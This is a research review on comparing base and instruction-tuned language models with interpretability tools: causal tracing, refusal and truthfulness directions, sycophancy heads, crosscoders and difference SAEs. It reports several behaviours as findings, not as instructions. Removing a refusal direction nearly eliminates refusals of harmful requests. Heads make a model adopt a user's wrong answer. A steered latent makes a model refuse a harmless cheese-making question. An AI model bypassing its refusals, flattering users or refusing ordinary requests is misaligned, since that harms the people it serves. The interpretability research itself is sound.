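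Plain prompts are the simplest shared format, and they suit tasks that resemble ordinary text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on choosing between "a" and "an", and between "is" and "are" in sentences that required arithmetic. For the "is"/"are" task, the study removed from the base models' prompt the instruction to repeat and complete the sentence, which made little difference. The base models did slightly better on "a"/"an" and the instruction-tuned models did much better on "is"/"are", so a single task would have given a misleading picture of which version was more capable.

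When a task needs explanation, a few worked examples can show the base model what to do. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used six examples to compare seven base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether texts fit various descriptions. They also ran six of the post-trained models in chat mode. Every base model put at least 99% of its probability on "yes" or "no", so the examples had conveyed the form of the answer.

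The worked examples also changed the results. On a general measure of capability, the post-trained Qwen2.5 14B scored higher than the 7B version in chat mode (2.00 to 1.66) but lower when both had the worked examples (1.61 to 2.03). The study also classified concepts by whether more capable models would be able to convey them to one another. Adding the base models' results changed 319 of these classifications, while adding the post-trained models' results with the worked examples changed 430, so changing the format alone had at least as large an effect as adding the base models.

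Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic objection to testing base models on reasoning. A base model learns to produce likely text, so a wrong answer may not be a failed attempt at a right one. It might continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is incorrect, as a textbook might. They argue that worked examples only partly solve this, because the model may copy the examples' format or how often each answer appears in them.

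Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts like "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and another 7,600 in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." Most models usually completed the first kind with "Sam made dinner" and the second with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. The researchers conclude that a simple copying pattern can look like logic. They did not run the same prompts on instruction-tuned models, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training removes the pattern. Their objection applies less to interventions on a model's internals. A researcher can measure how a component changes the next token whether or not the model is attempting the task, but needs more evidence before calling the component a reasoning circuit.

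Scoring can also add a difference between the two models, because a base model often surrounds its answer with other text. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) uses a small separate model to extract the final answer from each output. The extractor isn't given the question, so it can't solve the problem itself.

A base can score zero on a task even if it has the mechanism being studied. Every base that Wang and colleagues tested scored 0%, and they concluded that post-training creates the ability to handle links and tokens correctly. But instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters also scored 0%, and a base may fail because it can't keep up an exchange with an online service. Spangher and colleagues guarded against such problems by including simple rules with known answers, such as whether a text is shorter than the median. If a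 base fails an easy control task in the same format, its failure on the main task is not evidence that it lacks the mechanism.

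## Testing whether a known mechanism was there before post-training

People tend to blame post-training when an instruction-tuned model defers to a user's wrong answer. Researchers who have found the mechanism behind such a behaviour can test part of this explanation by looking for the same mechanism in the base model. If it is there, post-training did not create it, but may have strengthened it or changed how the model uses it.

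Researchers commonly use one of three tests: they repeat the original search in the base model and compare the locations, move activations or directions from one model into the other, or measure how much each component affects the output in both models. A mechanism can pass one test and fail another, because two models may hold different information in the same place or depend on the same component to different degrees.

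### Repeating the search in the base model

Causal tracing finds the places in a model where a piece of information affects the answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to compare Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruction-tuned versions on simple facts. A typical pair of statements is "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four labelled examples, the model has to label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". The test has three steps:

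1. Run the model on the true statement and save the activations at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the false statement and save those activations too.
3. Run it on the false statement again, replacing the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the true statement. Repeat this for every layer and token.

After each replacement, the researchers measured how far the model leaned towards "TRUE":

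M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

A high value of M means the replaced activation carried information that separates the two statements. Averaging M over many pairs gives a map of the model, with layers on one axis and tokens on the other. Du and colleagues scaled each map from 0 to 1, set values in the lower half of the range to 0, and sorted those in the upper half into ten steps. They then correlated the base model's map with the instruction-tuned model's.

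Across seven sets of statements, the correlations ranged from 0.9805 to 0.9978 for Llama and from 0.9838 to 0.9985 for Mistral. In both versions of Llama, the influential positions were the subject, the object and the last token. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training hardly changes where a model stores facts.

The correlations are so high partly because of how the maps were processed. Setting the lower half of the range to 0 makes the maps agree exactly at all the unimportant places. On statements of the form "x is smaller than y", the two Llama maps correlated at 0.98 even though they differed by 0.5, half of the full scale, in at least one place. A comparison with an unrelated model would show how much of the agreement comes from shared ancestry. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and split the city statements into tokens in the same pattern, so a researcher could correlate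 their maps. If that correlation were also 0.98, the agreement between the Llama maps would reflect how language models in general handle such sentences.

The test also requires both models to be able to do the task. A version of Mistral 7B with only SFT gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements about Spanish words, so almost any replacement seemed to produce the right answer. The correlation between its map and the base model's was −0.08.

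### Moving activations and directions between the models

Two models with matching maps may still represent the information differently. To test this, Du and colleagues saved activations from one model and inserted them into the other. This can work between a base model and its post-trained version because fine-tuning starts from the base's weights and usually leaves most directions with the same meaning. Base activations almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained activations often failed in the base. The researchers infer that the base's representations of facts remain usable after post-training, and that post-training adds new ones. They show the results as heat maps without success rates, so the size of the asymmetry is hard to judge.

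They then tested a direction for truthfulness, the difference between average activations on true and false statements. They used six sets of statements, computing the direction from five and testing it on the other. A classifier built from the base model's direction identified true statements in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 81% to 99% accuracy, always within four percentage points of a classifier built from the instruction-tuned model's own direction.

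The base direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues added it to the instruction-tuned model's activations to turn "FALSE" answers into "TRUE", and subtracted it to do the opposite. They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change in P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"). In Llama, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the instruction-tuned model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. On any one set of statements, the two scores differed by at most 0.04 in Llama and 0.02 in Mistral.

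Refusal gave a different result. The researchers computed a refusal direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They then removed it from the instruction-tuned model on 100 harmful requests and added it on 100 harmless ones. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned models refused.

| Instruction-tuned model | Harmful requests, unaltered | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, unaltered | Own direction added | Base direction added |
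|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, most of the reduction achieved with the model's own direction, though Du and colleagues count Qwen as a failure too.

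They describe refusal as transferring only from the post-trained model back to the base. Their own tables cover only transfer from the base to the post-trained model. For the reverse, they rely on Kissane and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that an instruction-tuned model's refusal direction also works in its base.

A poor estimate of the base direction could explain part of the asymmetry. With a plain "User:" and "Assistant:" layout, the Llama base refused only 21% of harmful requests, so there were few refusals from which to estimate the direction. The researchers also chose the most effective token position separately for each model, using the fourth from the end in the base and the last in the instruction-tuned version. But the base direction did affect refusal, since adding it raised the base's own refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%.

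Successful backward transfer, in which adding the instruction-tuned model's direction makes the base model refuse, shows only that the base's later layers can turn that direction into a refusal. The base may not produce the direction itself when given a harmful request. To find out, a researcher would measure the base's activations along the direction on harmful and harmless requests, then remove the direction and check whether the base refuses less often.

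Transfer can also be partial. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors to improve mathematics scores and swapped them between related models. It scored each swap as a share of the gain that the receiving model got from its own vectors:

relative gain = (score with the other model's vectors − score with none) / (score with its own vectors − score with none)

In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, vectors from the instruction-tuned model produced 28% of the gain that the base model's own vectors did. In two groups of Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 36% and 38%. Describing these vectors only as "transferable" would hide the loss of more than half the effect.

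Researchers can also copy weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied attention heads that make a model abandon a correct answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". They copied some of these heads' weights from the Llama 3.1 8B base into a version that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on its Tülu 3 examples. On a fixed set of questions, the fine-tuned model chose the suggested wrong answer 80% of the time before the change and 81% to 82% of the time after it. Copying early layers from the fine-tuned model into the base made the base follow cues more often, so the method could change the behaviour. The copied head weights therefore don't account for the difference between the two models. But the heads still received their input from the fine-tuned model's other layers, where the relevant change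 may lie.

### Comparing the effect of each component

The third test measures how much each component matters in each model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* did this for the attention heads that lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to adopt a user's wrong answer. The researchers ran each multiple-choice question once without an opinion and once with a wrong answer stated in the prompt. They then replaced one head's output in the second run with its output from the first. Let Δ be the score of the original answer minus the score of the suggested one, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The head's effect is:

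effect = (Δ after replacement − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

A value of 0 means that the replacement changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference.

The researchers found one group of heads in the first 17 layers that carries the user's opinion and another in later layers that retrieves the answer. To tell the groups apart, they also swapped the letters on two answer choices without stating any opinion, and only the later heads mattered in this test. On questions where the instruction-tuned model had agreed with the user's wrong opinion, replacing the outputs of the four strongest early heads reduced that agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

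Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base and instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned model's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. The later heads barely changed, and nine of the ten strongest were the same in both models. The study concludes that post-training amplified the heads that carry the opinion and barely changed answer retrieval.

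The comparison of 0.116 with 0.051 probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose those ten heads for their strength in the instruction-tuned model. Some will have ranked highly by chance and would look weaker in any second measurement. The results for all the early heads avoid this problem. Across them, the effects in the two models correlated at 0.68, and a regression of the instruction-tuned model's effects on the base's had a slope of 1.33. A regression slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the ratio here is:

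1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 1.96

The early heads' effects were thus about twice as spread out in the instruction-tuned model. For the later heads, the same calculation gives 1.01 / 0.96 ≈ 1.05. Both results support the study's conclusion, although the instruction-tuned model's prompts still used the chat template.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compared backup components, which seem to compensate when researchers disable another part of a model. The task was again to judge statements true or false. In each of four instruction-tuned models, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers shifted such a neuron's activation from its normal value a towards its value a′ on the opposite statement:

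a → a + k(a′ − a)

At k = 1 the neuron takes the value it would have on the opposite statement, and at k = 4 it is far outside its normal range. At each k, the researchers measured how much later components contributed to the right verdict. Many of these contributions were negative in the unaltered model, but as k grew they shrank toward zero and then became positive. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components respond to the main neurons' signal all the time, so they do not switch on in response to damage.

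The researchers repeated the experiment on the base models, using the same prompts without a chat template and only statement pairs that both versions judged correctly. In each model family, they highlighted four backup components from the instruction-tuned model, and all four also came to support the right verdict in the base model. The table shows one component's contribution at the strongest setting and the share of the lost margin that the backups restored.

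| Family | Contribution in base | Contribution in instruction-tuned | Share restored in base | Share restored in instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.28 | Not given | Not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.79 | 3.97 | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.15 | 8.74 | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.65 | 3.00 | 24–25% | 8–11% |

The contributions are larger in the instruction-tuned models, but the shares are larger in the base models because those models separated true from false statements much less strongly. Whether post-training "amplified" the backups therefore depends on whether they are measured by contribution or by share, and researchers should report which they used. This problem affects the sycophancy result less because its measure already divides by the total effect of the user's opinion.

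The contributions in the table also come from activations that the models would not normally produce. Ahmad and colleagues started from components they had found in the instruction-tuned models, so they could not have discovered a backup that existed only in a base model.

### Present, amplified or used differently

To call a mechanism present in the base model, a researcher needs to show that it has a causal effect there, as several studies have done. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) found that the attention heads representing the task in a prompt largely overlapped between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and had comparable causal effects in both. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, started instead with heads that a base model uses to learn made-up labels from examples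 in its prompt, and found that these heads still served that function after instruction tuning.

A claim of amplification also requires evidence that the same components have a larger effect after post-training, measured on a stated scale. Studies that sort components into "active" and "inactive" can mistake an amplified component for a new one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) calls attention heads "emergent" if they belong to the post-trained model's circuit for a task but not to the original model's. A head whose effect rose from just below the cutoff for inclusion to just above it would count as emergent. The study disabled the emergent heads in the post-trained model, which shows that they matter there but not that they had no effect before post-training.

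Post-training may also leave a mechanism in place but make the model's output depend on it less. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) examined repetition priming, in which a word becomes more predictable once it has already appeared. Disabling ten attention heads that attend to the earlier occurrence reduced the priming score from 6.89 to 2.62 in base Llama 3 and from 5.52 to 1.84 in base Qwen2.5. Disabling random heads left the scores at 6.12 and 5.21. Disabling the ten heads affected the instruction-tuned models less. The study suggests that these models still retrieve the earlier word but filter the result before it affects the output.

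Failing to find a mechanism in a base model under one prompt format is weak evidence that it is absent. Gupta and colleagues compared six base models with their post-trained versions in chat format, and post-training seemed to make four of them more likely to follow wrong cues. In plain text, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four. Most of the base models had rarely answered correctly in chat format, so there were few correct answers for wrong cues to change.

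A mechanism can also be present but too weak to determine the output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed to write "an" before a word such as "accountant", even though they had internal features for the upcoming word. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. These models were instruction-tuned, but a researcher can try the same amplification in a base model before concluding that it lacks a mechanism.

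None of the three tests identifies the training stage responsible for a change. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's tendency to refuse. Adding the Llama base's refusal direction made the Tülu 3 SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests and the Instruct model only 8%. However, the two models come from the same base through separate training recipes, so any difference in their data or training could explain the gap.

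## Searching for unknown differences between the two models

Researchers often don't know in advance what post-training changed, so they have no specific mechanism to look for in the base model. Model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model, can suggest candidate mechanisms. Its most common tools learn a large dictionary of concepts from both models' activations, then pick out the entries that seem to belong to only one model.

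Many of the errors arise in that last step. In one comparison of two Gemma models, the original method labelled 3,176 entries as new in the instruction-tuned model, but about two-thirds of them were also present in the base model.

### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

Each activation in Gemma 2 2B contains 2,304 numbers, probably far fewer than the concepts the model can represent. Directions for different concepts therefore overlap, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate the concepts using a dictionary that may have tens of thousands of entries, called latents.

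For an activation x, an SAE computes the strength fⱼ of each latent j and adds up the latents' directions dⱼ in proportion:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · x + aⱼ)

x̂ = Σ fⱼdⱼ + c

Training adjusts the vectors eⱼ and dⱼ and the constants aⱼ and c to minimize:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each latent's strength, so most latents stay at zero. Researchers then read the texts on which a latent is most active and propose a concept for it.

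Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this idea to two models at once. Let x be the base model's activation and y the instruction-tuned model's activation on the same token. A crosscoder computes one strength per latent from both activations, but gives each latent two output vectors, uⱼ for the base and vⱼ for the instruction-tuned model:

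fⱼ = max(0, pⱼ · x + qⱼ · y + aⱼ)

x̂ = Σ fⱼuⱼ + c₁ and ŷ = Σ fⱼvⱼ + c₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖)

If a latent helps to rebuild only y, training should shrink uⱼ towards zero. The relative norm measures how far this has gone:

rⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖uⱼ‖, ‖vⱼ‖)]

A latent's relative norm difference is 1 if its base vector has zero length, 0 if its instruction-tuned vector does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call latents with values from 0 to 0.1 "base-only", from 0.4 to 0.6 "shared" and from 0.9 to 1 "chat-only", where "chat" means the instruction-tuned model.

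Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell clearly into three groups: those shared by both models, and between four and five thousand specific to each. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found the same three groups in Gemma 2 2B, using only public weights and text. The clean separation suggested that post-training had added a modest number of new concepts to a mostly unchanged model, but Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of the latents specific to one model.

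### Why old concepts can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a concept that the base also has. They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept has strength 0.4 in the base and 1 in the instruction-tuned model, and the latent's activation is 1 whenever the concept is present. The best length n for the base vector minimizes:

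(0.4 − n)² + λn

The solution is n = 0.4 − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, the base vector shrinks to 0, while the instruction-tuned vector keeps a length of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The relative norm is then exactly 1, the value for a pure chat-only latent, even though the base model represents the concept at 40% of the instruction-tuned model's strength. The reconstruction error now includes what the latent should have explained in the base model.

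This pressure comes from a deliberate choice to add the lengths of the two vectors in the loss instead of taking the length of one combined vector. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this encourages latents to belong to one model. If the vector for one model has length 1, adding a vector of length 0.1 for the other raises the penalty by 0.1. With one combined vector, the increase would be only √1.01 − 1 ≈ 0.005.

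The second problem is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two latents. A single shared latent with base vector u, chat vector v and activation f has a sparsity penalty of f(‖u‖ + ‖v‖). A base-only latent with vector u and a chat-only latent with vector v, both with activation f, have the same total penalty, f‖u‖ + f‖v‖. The reconstructions are also the same, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

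Decoupling is more likely when the two models use a concept on partly different texts. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only latents with nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). About 60% of the pairs were mainly active in different contexts. In those cases, both models had the concept, and the change was in when they used it.

### Checking a latent with latent scaling

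To test whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base, Minder and colleagues take its instruction-tuned vector v and measure how well it explains each model's activations. They call this latent scaling. For the base, they look for the multiplier β that makes the latent's contribution fit the activations best over many tokens i:

minimize Σ ‖βfᵢv − xᵢ‖²

If v has length 1, expanding the square gives β² Σ fᵢ² − 2β Σ fᵢ(xᵢ · v) plus a term without β. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

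β(base) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ · v) / Σ fᵢ²

The same formula with yᵢ in place of xᵢ gives β(chat), and the ratio of the two measures how much of the latent is present in the base:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the instruction-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Here is an invented example with four tokens:

| Token | Latent's activation f | Instruction-tuned activation along v | Base activation along v |
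|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The sum of the squared activations is 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. For the instruction-tuned model, β = (1.2 + 3.8 + 4.0)/9 = 1. For the base, β = (0.6 + 2.4 + 3.0)/9 ≈ 0.67. The ratio is therefore 0.67, so the latent is mostly shared, even if the crosscoder gave it a base vector of length zero. Token 1 doesn't affect the result because the latent is inactive there.

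Latent scaling can also identify the cause. The base activation is the sum of the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error, so a researcher can compute the ratio for each part. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the instruction-tuned model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The shrunken concept above, with strengths of 0.4 and 1, would be rejected because its error ratio is 0.4.

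### What changes with BatchTopK training

Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder with one they trained with BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents and used activations from layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. On a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK keeps the n × k strongest activations, weighted by the lengths of their output vectors, and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, about 100 latents are active per token.

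BatchTopK limits the number of active latents but doesn't penalize the length of their vectors, so it removes the pressure that causes complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared concept uses two of the limited number of active latents instead of one. The table shows how many latents looked new based on their relative norm, and how many of those were false, meaning they had a ratio above 0.6. The last two rows compare an instruction-tuned model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning.

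| Pair | L1: apparently new | L1: false | BatchTopK: apparently new | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruction-tuned | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and instruction-tuned | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B instruction-tuned and Meditron3 | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
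| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Nemotron | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The L1 crosscoder exaggerated the number of new latents and found fewer real ones than the BatchTopK crosscoder. In the Gemma base and instruction-tuned pair, 979 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 L1 latents. The zeros in the last two rows don't mean that nothing changed. The medical pair had 55 BatchTopK latents with ratios below 0.4, though none had a relative norm of 0.9 or more.

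Many of the 134 chat-only latents in Gemma had a clear meaning. One was active when the user stated something false, another when the user asked about the model's own feelings, and several others were active for different kinds of reasons to refuse. Adding the latent for harmful requests while the model read "How do I make cheese?" made the model begin its answer with a refusal, on the grounds that cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions.

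About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the chat template's special tokens. These tokens matter to how the instruction-tuned model works, but the base model may have had little or no training on them. The open replication used plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. A researcher can train on both formats and be more cautious about latents that appear only with the official template.

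BatchTopK still favors latents that the two models share. For example, a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model contributes 1.2 in total, so it displaces one that lowers the error by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents and more decoupling, but it didn't increase the number of latents that were truly specific to the chat model.

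Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw a related effect in L1 crosscoders, where latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated texts. They suggest that because the dictionary has limited space, an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to be learned. Reserving about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared concepts, with a lower sparsity penalty on those latents, made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

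Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve some latents for each model and fix the other model's output vectors at zero. On artificial data with known answers, their version found more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives. Because the method sets these vectors to zero, the relative norm is no longer evidence that a concept is exclusive. They therefore train a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, apply it to each latent's vector, and check whether steering with the result produces the same behaviour in the second model.

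Their method also works on models with different architectures. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, it found a Qwen latent that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The two models have no common base, so this difference between the releases is not evidence about either model's post-training.

### Training on one model or on the difference

A simpler method is to train an ordinary SAE on the instruction-tuned model and use latent scaling to find the latents that explain little of the base model's activations. A researcher may be able to reuse a published SAE instead of training one. This method can easily miss a concept that the base model already had but the instruction-tuned model uses in new contexts, because one latent covers both the old and the new uses.

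Another option is a difference SAE, which learns its dictionary from y − x, the change in the activation on each token. Activations that post-training didn't change cancel out, so the dictionary doesn't have to describe the whole model. The subtraction makes sense for a base model and its fine-tuned version, because directions mostly keep their meaning, but not for separately trained models such as Llama and Qwen. A difference latent also doesn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that became stronger.

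*SAE on activation differences* describes a way to choose among the 18,000 latents of such a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers picked the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed most and estimated how much each latent would narrow the gap there. One latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". A hybrid that used the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the instruction-tuned model's layers after that ended an offer of help with this phrase in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding the latent reduced this to 2%. Another latent made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers.

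### How much of the difference a dictionary captures

Interpretable latents may still cover only a small part of what separates the models. Minder and colleagues tested this on 512 chats by passing the base model's layer-13 activations to the remaining layers of the instruction-tuned model. They measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities p were from the instruction-tuned model's own probabilities q, using the KL divergence:

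KL = Σ p log(p / q)

They then added the crosscoder's estimate of the change, ŷ − x̂, to the base activations and measured again. The share of the gap that this closes is:

recovery = 1 − KL(with the addition) / KL(base activations alone)

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders both recovered 59% of the difference between the two models over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. The L1 crosscoder's main fault was therefore in how it labelled latents. Among the latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half recovered 50% on the early tokens and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

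A follow-up experiment on the same Gemma pair also tested a difference SAE, which recovered 88%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The researchers also added back only what each dictionary had failed to reconstruct. The crosscoder's error recovered 60%, as much as its latents did, while the difference SAE's error recovered 30%. The figures for a dictionary and its error can add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't respond to the two additions independently.

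So a crosscoder's latents can omit a large part of what post-training changed. If no chat-only latent represents refusal, for example, the change may be in the reconstruction error. The crosscoder reconstructed almost 88% of the variance in the activations, but if the two models' activations are similar, the missing 12% or so can contain much of the difference between them. Variance explained is a poor guide for the difference SAE too. It explained 82% of the variance in its own data, compared with 91% for the SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model, yet it captured more of the behavioural difference.

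The difference SAE's advantage doesn't come only from having more latents, since a version with just 2,304 latents still recovered 82% of the gap. But the test favours it, because its training target is exactly the quantity that the test adds. The 88% is also measured against only part of what post-training did. The hybrid already uses the instruction-tuned model's later layers, so the gap excludes any change made by those layers. The result also comes from one layer of one small model.

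High recovery does not show that the latents match the model's own computations. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their latents reflect different processing or only different representations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) approaches this question by learning a sparse approximation of the change in computation in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the crosscoder to narrow fine-tuning, where researchers can compare methods on models with known changes.

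### When comparing outputs is enough

Researchers can also search for unknown differences by reading what the models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, automated this by giving two models the same 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described how each pair of responses differed, and the method grouped similar descriptions and summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A gives shorter answers". A judge model checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

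Using a language model to propose hypotheses had similar accuracy to a method based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the language model's hypotheses were more general. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model identified an increase in tables, while the SAE method identified an increase in the characters that form them. A direct count confirmed the change, from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%.

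The study used an SAE from a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, which processed the responses of both models. Neither method used the internals of the models being compared. The study therefore shows that an SAE adds little to reading the outputs, but it leaves open whether a crosscoder or a difference SAE would find more.

Researchers had fine-tuned one Gemma model to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this assumption because it rarely affected the model's responses to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the internals might have revealed it. More suitable prompts might have as well, so the case supports internal methods mainly when a researcher can't guess which prompts to use.

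Researchers also need internals to explain a difference they have already seen in the outputs. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) makes this argument about a model that got worse after a form of preference training. The scores showed the damage, but not whether the model had lost its instruction-following circuits or its representations had drifted. A dictionary is unnecessary if the question is only whether the new model uses more tables.

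### A procedure for an open-ended search

1. Compare the outputs first, on prompts from the intended use as well as general ones. Write down the differences before looking at any latents, so that they can serve as a check on what the dictionary finds.

2. Train a difference SAE with BatchTopK if the aim is to find changes that affect behaviour. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder if it matters whether a concept is shared, or if the two models have different architectures. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues needed about eight hours on an H100 chip per model to collect the activations and ten hours on an A100 to train each crosscoder.

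3. Apply latent scaling to every latent that looks new, using texts from outside the training set and both plain and chat formats. Report the ratios as well as the number of latents below a cutoff.

4. Run the recovery test with the dictionary and then with its error. If the error recovers as much as the latents do, present the list as a set of examples and not as an inventory of what changed.

5. Train the dictionary again with another random seed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, include instability across seeds among the known failure modes of SAEs. Then add or remove each important latent on new prompts, with a random direction of the same length as a control.

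A latent that passes these checks supports a claim that the models differ, such as "at layer 13, on these texts, the instruction-tuned model has a direction for false statements by the user that is nearly absent from the base, and adding it makes the model correct the user". It does not show that post-training created the concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned latent from an existing one that became active on different texts. The base might also represent the concept at another layer, or may already have been trained on instruction data. If a search finds nothing, a researcher can conclude only that this dictionary found no difference at the layer and on the texts it covered.

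## Finding which post-training stage produced a mechanism

A researcher who finds a real difference between a base model and its instruction-tuned version usually wants to know whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) or reinforcement learning (RL) produced it. The researcher can't tell from the two released models alone. Checkpoints saved between the stages narrow the possibilities but still leave several explanations. The most convincing evidence comes from repeating a stage with one factor changed.

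### One equation with three unknowns

Let m be a measurement of the mechanism or behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that a model helps with. If the developer ran SFT, DPO and RL once each in that order, the total change is the sum of three steps:

m(RL) − m(base) = [m(SFT) − m(base)] + [m(DPO) − m(SFT)] + [m(RL) − m(DPO)]

Here m(SFT) is the measurement at the end of SFT, and m(RL) is that for the final model. With a weight-only pair, a researcher can measure only the left side, and the steps on the right could have any sizes that add up to it. Testing more prompts makes the total more precise but does not show how to divide it among the steps. Measuring a second behaviour adds one equation and three more unknowns. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, calculating the missing terms would require checkpoints that Meta has not released.

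All the terms are available for OLMo 3 7B. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the model's checkpoints 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the answers safe or unsafe. The table's last column shows the safety score that Ettinger and colleagues published for the same stages.

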